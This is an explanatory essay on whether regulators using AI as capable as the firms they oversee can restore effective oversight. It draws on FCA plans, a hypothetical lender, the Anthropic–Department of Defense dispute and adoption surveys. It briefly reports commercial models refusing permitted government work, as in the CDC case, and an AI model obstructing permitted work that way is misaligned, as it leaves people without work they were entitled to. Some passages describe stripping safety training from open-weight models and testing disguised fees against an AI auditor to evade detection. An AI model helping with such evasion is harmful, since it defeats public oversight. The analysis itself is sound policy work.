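# Whether regulators with equally capable AI can restore effective oversight

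## The claim that regulators can answer AI with AI

A regulator is a public body with legal power to inspect, sue or penalise. Examples include tax offices, competition authorities, financial supervisors and the newer authorities that some governments have set up for artificial intelligence (AI). Their methods differ, but the core of their work is a long-established process in which officials obtain a company's records, compare them with the rules, and impose a penalty or go to court if they find a breach. Companies now have AI that can do a growing share of their side of this work, from bookkeeping to legal argument. People in AI governance, the field concerned with how societies control AI, disagree about whether regulators can still oversee such companies effectively by using the same AI.

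### Obedient AI and the person who commands it

Much AI safety research deals with systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them. The problem discussed here would remain even if researchers solved that one. An obedient AI is a system that reliably does what its user instructs, whatever the user's aims. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME in January 2024 that future systems would be "subservient to us", with goals that people set. If he is right, the system itself adds no danger, and the risk depends on who instructs it. The same system would prepare an accurate tax return for one user and, just as readily, accounts that hide a taxable profit for another.

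Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, so these models are not fully obedient, but the refusals are a weak barrier. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who works on AI risk, notes in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that users of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) can delete the code that imposes safety conditions or retrain the model to remove its safety training. Much of what a dishonest firm needs also looks like ordinary business, so a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still redraft a loan contract.

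The argument therefore turns from AI to the people who use it, whom the law can already restrain. Courts and regulators can fine people, revoke their licences or imprison them for what they order, whatever tool carries it out. LeCun relied on this in older remarks published by Gizmodo. Asked about a hedge fund's program that buys up food and destroys the rest of the world's supply to maximise returns, he answered that most companies merely maximise profits, that rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire, and that the same would hold for AI.

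That answer is only as good as the institutions that apply the rules, and those institutions were designed to deal with human opponents, who tire and charge by the hour. A firm with capable AI could send an authority more documents than its staff can read and contest every request for information at almost no cost. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Some regulators share the concern about speed, including Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of financial firms in the United Kingdom. His speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) starts from the view that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation, and PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster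 Than The Law* (2026) quotes him saying in it that "legislation will never keep up."

The mismatch has a precedent. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces modern American regulation to the railroads, whose rates judges and legislatures could not handle quickly or skillfully enough. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose experts used statistics and the telegraph. In this account, the state caught up, but it needed a new kind of institution as well as new tools.

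### Who makes the reply

One response to this worry is that regulators can now use AI too. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, gives one of the fuller versions of this argument. One of its three reasons for the US federal government to adopt advanced AI is that doing so would help democratic oversight keep up with the technological power of other groups. Groups that integrate capable AI may make large profits and use them to gain political influence, or use AI directly for lobbying. Companies that supply the AI have additional leverage, because a government that depends on them and lacks experienced staff is poorly placed to oversee them. Vaintrob argues that without better compliance tools, AI companies and AI systems might take consequential actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise.

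Vaintrob's essay proposes specific ways for regulators to use AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, could scan for early signs of market manipulation and target its enforcement to recover more illegal profits. The Bureau of Industry and Security could monitor compliance with export controls automatically. Yet Vaintrob claims less than the popular form of the reply, arguing that oversight will fail without AI but not that it will succeed with it. Vaintrob finds that the government is adopting AI more slowly than the private sector and that poor judgement and polarisation also affect how well a state responds, and warns that hasty adoption could let outsiders subvert government systems.

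British regulators have gone further towards making this reply official policy. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on retail finance requested by the FCA's board, concludes that regulators, firms and their partners will need "many of the same AI capabilities" as attackers. These attackers are fraudsters and hackers, against whom banks and their regulator are on the same side. For oversight of the banks themselves, the review recommends an "agentic supervisory model" built on AI agents, which its glossary defines as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy and use tools to reach specific goals. Supervisory agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence against the supervisor's expectations, draft requests for information, and look across firms for patterns that no single firm can see. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene.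 Because the plan relies on firms to supply timely, structured data, a firm can affect what the agents are able to notice by shaping the data it supplies.

The FCA took up the idea within months. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026) in October, and Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported that the authority aims to automate more supervision and step in sooner when it identifies problems. According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), one planned agent will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions, and the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, plans agents "to detect consumer harms at scale". Volume explains much of this. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports that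 about 60,000 businesses will soon enter the FCA's anti-money-laundering supervision, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates. Firms are using agents too. In a Bank of England and FCA survey summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 full responses came from firms that had deployed them. A tool that helps officials get through a long queue of mostly honest firms is useful, but it has not yet been tested against a firm that uses its own AI to mislead them.

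Technologists such as LeCun put the reply more boldly. When TIME asked him what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate gave an AI that goal, he said that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, good systems taking down the bad ones as police or armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would hold in a world of freely available AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons while the police keep the legal monopoly. His argument assumes that the good AIs will be superior, not merely equal, because he expects open development to keep well-meaning people ahead. Police also prevail over armed citizens partly because they have legal authority and an organisation behind them. A regulator has a similar advantage over a firm, since it can demand records and impose penalties, and the firm can do neither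 in return. If both sides have equally capable AI, the reply depends heavily on those powers.

The science-fiction writer David Brin reaches a similar position by considering speed. His essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs that cheat or lie, so people should set them to compete and inform on one another. Brin adds the condition that each AI must have its own identity. Obedient AI fits this scheme badly, because a system that does whatever its user instructs will not inform on that user. An AI under someone else's command has to do the informing, and a regulator is the obvious candidate to command it. Brin (2023) also does not expect rivalry to be enough on its own, and agreed with a reader in a blog post that competitive games need "rules and referees".

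Amodei has defended a version of this claim for whole states. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises an essay in which he urges democracies to use AI for national defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own people. The exception matters for domestic regulation too, because a tool that lets the state watch a powerful company could also let it watch everyone else.

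Caputo argues that American administrative law has long faced a "capability-accountability trap," in which an agency sophisticated enough to govern a complex industry becomes too complex for courts, Congress and the public to follow. AI might help with both capability and accountability. Agencies could use it to process large numbers of claims and comments, and their overseers could use it to question the resulting decisions at much lower cost. Like Vaintrob, Caputo thinks the tools will help only if institutions also change. For Caputo, this means new legal duties, including a requirement to keep a file documenting each AI system an agency relies on.

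### One firm and three stages

Merrow Credit is a hypothetical online lender whose owner directs capable, obedient AI. The law caps the charges on a loan at 40% of the sum borrowed, and every compulsory fee that a borrower pays to the lender counts towards the cap. Merrow may therefore charge up to £400 on a £1,000 loan. It already charges £380 in interest, and the owner tells the AI to find another £90 per loan.

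The AI could add a compulsory £90 fee and record it as payment for an optional budgeting service. The total would come to £470, and Merrow would have committed a violation, which is conduct that breaks a rule in force. Alternatively, a sister company could sell each applicant a £90 membership, and Merrow could lend only to members. The borrower would pay the same amount, but the text of the cap would not count the fee because it no longer goes to the lender. This is a loophole, which is conduct that complies with the text of a rule but defeats its purpose. A regulator can punish the false entry under existing law. To act against the membership scheme, it may need a new rule or a court willing to interpret the cap by its purpose.

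Suppose Merrow chooses the false entry. Oversight then has three stages. In an *audit*, the regulator obtains the loan records and its AI searches them for signs that borrowers never chose the budgeting service. Some borrowers did choose it, and if the AI flags one of their loans, the result is a false positive, in which a lawful act is marked as a violation. A system that wrongly flags one lawful loan in a hundred would produce 2,000 false positives for every 200,000 lawful loans, and someone has to sort them out. *Litigation* begins when Merrow disputes the finding. Both sides use AI to search documents and draft arguments, and a judge or tribunal decides. In *enforcement*, which here means only the last stage, the regulator collects the fine, gets borrowers their money back and checks that the fee does not return under another name.

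### The premises

According to this reply, regulators with equally capable AI can restore effective oversight. Oversight is effective when regulators find serious violations often enough, and penalise them heavily enough, that firms mostly comply. The argument needs eight premises.

1. The regulator obtains equal tools. A licence for the model that Merrow uses may not be enough, because running AI takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. With a tenth of Merrow's compute, the regulator can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same agent.
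2. It deploys them. Officials have to use the tools on real cases, and an AI system that stays in a pilot project audits nobody.
3. It can find violations. Given the right records, its AI picks out the disguised fee without burying staff in false positives.
4. It can see the evidence. The records have to reach the regulator unaltered. If the owner's instruction to find another £90 never leaves Merrow's servers, skill at reading loan books will not reveal it.
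5. It may lawfully act on what it finds. The law has to let the regulator gather the data, give software a part in the decision, and rely on the result against Merrow.
6. It wins, and the penalty deters. Merrow's AI will argue the defence, and a fine smaller than the income from the fee is just another business expense.
7. It aims at powerful actors. The AI that could audit Merrow could also comb through the benefit claims of Merrow's borrowers, who have less money for lawyers.
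8. Its own AI is directed to the public's ends. The regulator's system is obedient too, and an official or minister who commands it could spare Merrow as a favour or use it against Merrow's rivals.

The conclusion depends on all eight requirements holding well enough, but not perfectly. Human officials have never caught every violation either. A hypothetical example shows how the requirements combine. Suppose lenders like Merrow commit 100 serious violations in a year. Records that reveal the violation reach the regulator in 70 cases, its AI recognises 60% of those, the law permits action on 90% of what it recognises, and the regulator wins 80% of the cases it brings. About 30 violations would then end in a penalty, which could be enough to deter lenders if the penalties are large compared with the gains.

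If lenders hide the records that reveal a violation in 90 of the 100 cases, the same AI, with the same law and success rate in court, leads to about four penalties. An AI that recognised every violation in the records it received would raise that number only to about seven. Better tools cannot make up for evidence the regulator never receives, though larger penalties might make up for a modest detection rate.

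The choice of targets and the control of the regulator's AI do not fit into this multiplication. A regulator could do everything else on the list well and still use all its capacity to pursue small debtors or the enemies of whoever is in office. Its detection rate would look excellent even though Merrow was still charging the £90.

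## What it means for a regulator's AI to be equally capable

The first of the eight premises is that the regulator obtains AI as capable as the firm's. Apart from compute, what a model can do for its user depends on its version, any extra training for the task, and which requests it refuses. A regulator can match a firm on one of these and be far behind on another.

### Testing equality on Merrow Credit

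Suppose Merrow and its regulator both license a model from the same developer. The regulator no longer has a weaker system, which might fail to connect Merrow's loans with the memberships that its sister company sells. But developers replace their models often. If Merrow switches to a new version in March and security checks delay the regulator's switch until September, Merrow can design a fee in June with better AI than the regulator has. The delay matters less for audits, because a regulator that examines June's loans a year later may have a newer model than the one that designed the fee. It does more harm when both sides work at the same time, as they do in court.

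A regulator may also have less computing power than the company it oversees, which matters much more for detecting rare violations than common ones. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes to read a loan file, and Merrow has 200,000 files. With 5,000 agents, Merrow can read them all in under seven hours. A regulator with 50 agents would need about four weeks, so it might read a random 2,000 overnight instead. If Merrow put the false fee on a tenth of its loans, the sample would contain about 200 of them, and having fewer agents would hardly matter. If Merrow put the fee on only 20 loans, the sample would have about an 18% chance of containing any of them.

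Extra training, or tuning, could favour either side. Merrow can tune its copy on years of its own files and complaints. The regulator knows Merrow less well, but it may hold data from many lenders. A model tuned on that data could learn which fees are ordinary across the market.

Refusals are likely to hurt the regulator more than Merrow. To test its detection system, the regulator might ask the model to write 500 loan files containing disguised fees, which a commercial model could treat as a request for help with fraud. Merrow only has to ask for a membership contract. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, had a similar problem in 2025. It was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross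 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix this. National security users had a separate version, Claude Gov, with looser terms of use and a monitoring system that could not intervene. A supplier can therefore give the state a more permissive tool than its other customers get, if it chooses to.

Even identical copies of a model can produce unequal results, because Merrow can test its disguises before the regulator sees the records. Suppose the model recognises 90% of disguised fees. Merrow has one copy write 50 versions of a disguise and a second copy audit each one. About five pass, and Merrow uses one of them. When the regulator runs the same model on the same records, it will probably miss the fee too. The regulator can weaken this tactic by using instructions and comparison data that Merrow cannot copy, or by adding a different model. For detection,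 a different model of similar strength may serve the regulator better than an identical one.

### What developers keep for themselves

Merrow buys its AI in the same market as its regulator, so it is plausible that the two have roughly equal AI. This is much less plausible when the regulated firm develops AI itself, because a developer can use a model before anyone else has it and decides who gets it next.

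Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos followed that order. In April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use the model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and it later gave government partners access. The district court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Parts of the US government therefore got the model early, but they did so because Anthropic offered it, and for work that both sides wanted done.

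OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and the company reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Such limits are justified on safety grounds, since the same skills would help criminals, but they leave the developer with abilities that an ordinary regulator lacks. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, so outsiders could read the results but not use the model.

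Developers can also run more AI agents than regulators can. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. Those agents presumably do the company's ordinary work rather than resist regulators. But a company with that many agents could assign a small fraction of them to a regulatory dispute and still outnumber the agents a small regulator could run.

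Vaintrob lists early access to the best models among the lasting advantages of AI companies and other firms that adopt AI quickly. If AI progress accelerates, those who get each model a fixed number of months later will fall further behind in capability. Vaintrob says in the same essay that a plateau in AI progress, or more direct government control of development, could narrow the gap.

### What governments see before release

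Governments get some access to unreleased models. The main American channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and testing can take place in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated terms.

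The UK AI Security Institute, which also works by agreement with developers, has had comparable access. In September it reported on tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which catch hacking requests, switched off. Official testers can therefore face fewer refusals than paying customers.

Evaluators receive a model in order to measure it. The stated purposes of the CAISI agreements are evaluation, research and information-sharing, and a financial regulator does not gain a tool for reviewing loan books just because another department has tested one. Testing does help indirectly, since officials who know what a new model can do can anticipate what firms will do with it.

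The American government also cannot insist on reviewing a model before launch. An executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day review window for the most cyber-capable models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and that officials have no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

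The centre is small and unsettled. According to an Associated Press report of November 2026, carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

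### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

If a regulator rents its AI, the supplier sets the terms of use, decides what the model refuses to do, and can end the service. A supplier that is also the firm under investigation, or one of its peers, has a motive to use that control to hinder the regulator. No public case shows a developer doing this to its own regulator. The closest case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War.

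The Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply its services without the restrictions.

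On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. As a result, the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude from their systems, the Federal Housing Finance Agency ended all use, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, but it took a tool away from agencies that supervise markets, mortgage finance and reactors. In this case a president cut regulators off, whereas the reply to obedient AI usually treats the supplier as the party that might do so.

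Anthropic had far less power over the copies the government already had. The district court found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or read the Department's prompts. It could enforce its usage policy only as a contract. But a deployed model does not improve, so the customer needs a newly trained one to get better performance. If the supplier stops providing new models, the government keeps a working tool that gradually falls behind newer ones.

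The courts split over what the government could do in return. In August the district court ruled that the ban and the designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but left the Department free to choose another vendor. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation under a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers risks from "any person", while the one in the California case concerns an "adversary". The appeals court also found that the designation was prompted by Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

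For regulators, the most relevant part of the appeal is how the judges understood control. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that they found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. They also relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether the Department's conclusion was reasonable and resolved doubts in the government's favour. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would have interfered, but better evidence that a careful customer can worry about what a supplier builds into a model. A regulator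 has more reason to worry if it is investigating that supplier.

An ordinary regulator is probably in a weaker position than the Department was in this dispute. The Department had a contract worth up to $200 million to offer, other vendors to turn to, and judges reluctant to overrule it on national security. A consumer credit regulator has little of this. If its supplier put a ban on mass surveillance in their contract, the two might disagree over whether the regulator could scan every borrower's payments, and the supplier's interpretation could determine how widely the regulator searched.

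### Ways to depend less on suppliers

Open-weight models are the most direct way for a regulator to avoid depending on a supplier. The regulator can keep its own copy, tune it and remove refusals that obstruct its work, and no supplier can take the copy back. However, these models are somewhat less capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best models. That lag matters little for an audit of last year's loans but more in a live dispute. The estimate also excludes models that outsiders have never tested, so the gap between open-weight models and a developer's best internal system is greater.

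Using several suppliers protects a regulator against a refusal by any one of them. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Department of Defense's chief technology officer, said that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move from Anthropic to competitors, MeriTalk reported. So switching is possible, though even a very large customer needed months. Having several suppliers helps less when a regulator targets the whole AI industry, because the suppliers may all oppose the same rule. Vaintrob recommends looking for legal or other ways to prevent extreme concentration among leading developers, partly because it reduces the government's bargaining power.

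With state-run computing, a regulator could run as many agents as its own machines could support, without a supplier seeing its queries or limiting its use. The regulator would still need a model. It could use an open-weight model or a licensed copy that the developer hands over and cannot access afterwards, an arrangement that Claude Gov shows to be workable. Public data centres alone would not give the regulator access to unreleased models.

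Regulators can get the models that developers use internally only by compelling access. A law could require a developer to give its regulator each of these models on the day it starts using it. Current American arrangements fall well short of this, and because Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act, the litigation did not settle whether that Act can override a supplier's restrictions. Even with compelled access, a regulator might not be able to trust the model. Vaintrob warns that officials may unknowingly rely on systems that somebody has shaped, in ways that are hard to detect, to serve a particular agenda. A regulator that audits a developer with the developer's own model faces that risk directly, and would want a second model from elsewhere, even a weaker one, to check the results.

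## How quickly agencies adopt AI

A regulator that has obtained a capable model still has to turn it into a working tool. Someone must pay for it, approve its security, connect it to the right records, train staff and change how the office handles cases. Firms face most of these steps too, but tend to complete them faster. The result is an adoption lag, the time between when firms start using an AI capability and when regulators do.

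### From a budget request to a working tool

The causes of delay are easiest to see in the American federal government. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, draws on agencies' lists of their AI uses, federal job advertisements, and interviews with technologists from eight agencies. Suppose Merrow Credit's regulator worked under the same rules as these agencies and wanted AI to search loan files for disguised fees.

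An agency would first need money to adopt AI. The federal budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, so officials have to guess what AI will cost and do before anyone has built the model they will use. The Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for upgrading government systems, is more flexible and has supported AI projects worth $51 million. But applicants must write detailed plans covering several years and usually have to repay the award, and the fund recently paused for two months because its legal authority had lapsed.

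The agency then buys the system under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The White House Office of Management and Budget tried to speed up adoption with two memoranda in April 2025. In M-25-21, it told agencies to reduce bureaucratic restrictions on AI, according to a summary by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). M-25-22 covers buying AI. The OneGov programme also negotiates software prices centrally, so agencies do not each have to bargain for the same contract. A cheaper, quicker contract helps Merrow's regulator, but it shortens only the purchasing step.

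Security approval can keep a regulator on an older model for months, as in the earlier example of Merrow's June fee. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for authorising cloud services, was built around one large package of evidence submitted at the start. An agency's own authorisation to operate a system also depends on an assessment at a single point in time, and a major change usually requires another. The government is trying to shorten the process with a revised scheme, FedRAMP 20x.

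The tool also needs readable records. In a survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 46% of financial regulators named the availability and quality of data as an obstacle. Staff of the Inter-American Development Bank, who contributed to the report, point out that supervisors need a legal mandate to request more than balance sheets and income statements. If Merrow's regulator receives only annual accounts, it cannot use a model to identify which borrowers paid for a budgeting service they never chose.

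Agencies are also short of staff with AI skills. Brookings counted more than 56,000 advertisements for technical federal jobs since 2016, of which only about 1,600 mentioned AI skills. The share mentioning them had reached about 8% by 2024, after a recruitment drive, but AI hiring then fell as the second Trump administration cut the workforce. Between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026, agencies advertised 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the earlier recruits were still on probation when the cuts began and so were easier to dismiss, although Brookings could not establish how many left. Federal pay is also lower than in the private sector, and technical staff have few chances of promotion.

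Finally, the office has to change its procedures. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, describe a central bank whose AI agent identifies risks at the firms it supervises and suggests next steps to human analysts. The agent cut review time from a week to less than a day. But if Merrow's regulator has only enough investigators to open 20 cases a month, faster reviews would help it choose those cases better but not open more. To open more, it would have to spend the saved hours on investigations or have AI do part of that work too.

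### Surveys of financial regulators

The Cambridge survey is the broadest comparison of AI adoption by regulators and the firms they oversee. It covered 352 financial firms and 130 regulators, including central banks, between October 2025 and January 2026.

| Stage of AI adoption | Firms | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Very limited or none | 3% | 8% |
| Exploring | 16% | 40% |
| Piloting | 41% | 33% |
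| Scaling | 26% | 18% |
| Transforming | 14% | 2% |

Firms were about twice as likely as regulators to have reached one of the top two stages. The gap was similar for AI agents, with 52% of firms at least piloting them compared with 28% of regulators.

Part of the gap reflects differences between rich and poor countries. Among respondents from advanced economies, 51% of firms and 33% of regulators had reached the top two stages, compared with 32% and 10% in emerging and developing economies. Regulators in rich countries were behind their firms, but by much less than the most quoted figures suggest. Those figures are 14% for firms and 2% for regulators, and the 2% is only two regulators. The survey provides almost no evidence about the United States, because only two of the regulators operated in North America.

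The respondents volunteered and rated themselves, and organisations interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The stages also don't show what the AI was for. Firms mostly used it for internal work such as automating office processes and writing software, and the survey contains no evidence that 40% of them were using it to evade supervision. Regulators most commonly used AI to detect misconduct in markets. Of the 74 regulators for which this was relevant, seven had fully deployed such a tool and 16 were piloting one. These figures matter most for oversight, and they are lower than the general adoption rate.

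A second survey had similar results. Fernández and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 148 financial supervisors, in which 2% reported sustained use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Another 16% reported limited deployment. In a separate survey of the financial sector, 30% of institutions said they had fully deployed generative AI and 43% said particular teams were using it. The surveys' categories do not match exactly, so the often-cited contrast between 30% and 2% is less precise than it appears. Digital Transformation Solutions, one of the organisations behind the article by Fernández and colleagues, also owns a technology platform for governments and may benefit if governments conclude that they need to catch up.

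Many supervisors do not know how far behind the firms they oversee they are in adopting AI. Only 24% of the regulators that answered the Cambridge survey's question on the subject collected data on AI adoption by firms, and 43% neither collected it nor planned to within two years. Without this data, a regulator cannot easily tell whether its tools are adequate for the firms it oversees. Outsiders cannot calculate the lag from these surveys either, because each measured the share of organisations at a given stage only once and did not record how long regulators took to reach it.

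### Agencies with and without resources

American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Brookings counted 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, when 41 agencies reported. Some of the increase came from clearer instructions about what to report, and agencies still count differently. Some listed ordinary statistical software, in some cases several times. Among uses whose stage was recorded, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet been deployed.

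The growth was also concentrated in large agencies. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses each in 2025, while those with fewer than 1,000 reported five. Differences in their work explain some of this gap, but a small agency may still have to oversee a company with far more engineers than the agency has employees.

The length of an agency's AI inventory can be a poor guide to how much it uses AI in enforcement, as the example of the EPA, which enforces American pollution law, shows. According to E&E News' *EPA use of artificial intelligence skyrockets*, the agency's internal list grew from 17 entries in December 2024 to 103 within about a year, including systems that staff had only designed or imagined. The public inventory for 2025 had 82 numbered items, including pilots and retired projects, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress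 in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). The EPA classed only one deployed use as high-impact, a label the government reserves for AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects. That system uses past compliance records to rank large producers of hazardous waste for inspection. The deployment is probably recent, since an EPA strategy document from October 2025 still described a model for targeting inspections as a proof of concept.

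Even a good ranking system may not solve the EPA's main problem with these sites. The agency's inspector general found that the EPA and the states had inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large hazardous-waste producers between 2020 and 2024, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Watchdog*. Inspectors found violations at 4,661 of the inspected sites, or about 85%. If the 1,328 uninspected sites were similar, more than 1,100 of them also had violations. Better targeting could help inspectors reach the most serious cases first, but it can do little to raise such a high rate, so catching more violators takes more visits. But the agency has been losing staff, and Inside EPA's *EPA Weighs Expanded AI Uses In Response To White House Directive* (2025) reported that the EPA was considering more AI pilots to support those who remain.

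Some regulators can barely afford to start adopting AI. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, described its finances in evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). In 2012 the government set the commission's budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. The budget was the same in February 2026, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years, although she expected a small increase in the next financial year. Meanwhile, the commission had taken on more duties, including gender pay gap reporting. It has also said that its budget leaves no room for dedicated guidance on AI, as Local Government Lawyer reported. If the commission cannot pay for guidance, it is unlikely to build its own AI tools.

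At the same hearing, an official from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said that it employed about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Both Ofcom and the equality commission described the pace of change as a difficulty, but Ofcom said it had the resources to keep up. The commission, the poorer of the two, would be responsible for dealing with an employer that used AI to disguise discrimination, so the lag in such a case would depend on how quickly the commission could adopt AI.

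### What a 12-month lag costs

A lag in adopting AI can be expressed as a difference in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and find the longest tasks that a model completes at a set success rate. The UK AI Security Institute in May 2026 and Anthropic in June both estimated that this length doubles about every four months. If the lag is L months and the doubling time is d months, the newest model can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the regulator's model can. A 12-month lag covers three doublings, or a factor of 8, and a 24-month lag covers six, or a factor of 64.

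Suppose Merrow's AI can complete tasks that would take a skilled person 32 hours. With a 12-month lag, the regulator's AI can manage four-hour tasks, and with a 24-month lag it can manage half-hour ones. The gap depends heavily on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. If it doubled more slowly, every seven months, Merrow's AI could complete tasks about 3 times as long as the regulator's with the 12-month lag, and about 11 times as long with the 24-month lag.

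These factors probably overstate the practical gap. Checking one loan file for a disguised fee might take a person ten minutes, and all the models here can do that. The lag matters for longer work, such as tracing the fee through several companies and explaining why the arrangement breaks the law. Also, an AI that handles tasks eight times as long does not help Merrow hide eight times as many violations. The tests behind these estimates are largely software and hacking problems whose answers a computer can check, so progress on them may not carry over fully to accounts or legal argument.

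The newest model is also the wrong comparison for some firms. A lender that takes a year to adopt new AI has no lead over a regulator that takes just as long. The formula describes the gap best when the regulated company is an AI developer or another very fast adopter.

A regulator's lag also changes over time. If it replaced its model once a year with the newest available, and could do so instantly, the factor would start at 1 and reach 8 just before the next replacement. If each replacement first spent six months in security approval, the model would be six months old on its first day of use and 18 months old on its last, so the factor would run from about 3 to about 23. Faster approval of updates could therefore matter more than a faster first purchase, particularly because the regulator does not have to rebuild its data systems for each update.

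The calculation may understate the problem because it assumes that both sides use their models equally well. Vaintrob argues that organisations that use AI successfully gain profits and experience that make the next system easier to adopt. A regulator that buys the latest model after years without AI may still need time to learn which of the model's results to trust.

### The debate over faster adoption

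In the essay introduced earlier, Vaintrob argues that this kind of learning is a reason to start now. As of April 2025, she notes, job advertisements were four times as likely to be AI-related in the private sector as in the public sector. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than overall spending suggested. She argues that AI will bring regulators unfamiliar problems in quick succession, and that the extra administrative work will leave them less time to prepare for each.

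She also thinks that agencies that delay adopting AI are more likely to rush it later, because a crisis or conspicuous failure may push them to install it with less time to test it or build anything themselves. Agencies that start early can find mistakes while the systems' work is still limited, and can spend early savings on managing later systems.

One reason for agencies to adopt AI cautiously is the risk of error. Badly run automation has already caused serious hardship to people in the Netherlands and Australia. World Bank staff warn in the Cambridge report that over-reliance on AI could severely damage supervision, and conclude that supervisors must make the final decision and be able to explain it. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses deployed by American agencies in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. The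 safeguards may still exist, but outsiders cannot check them without that information.

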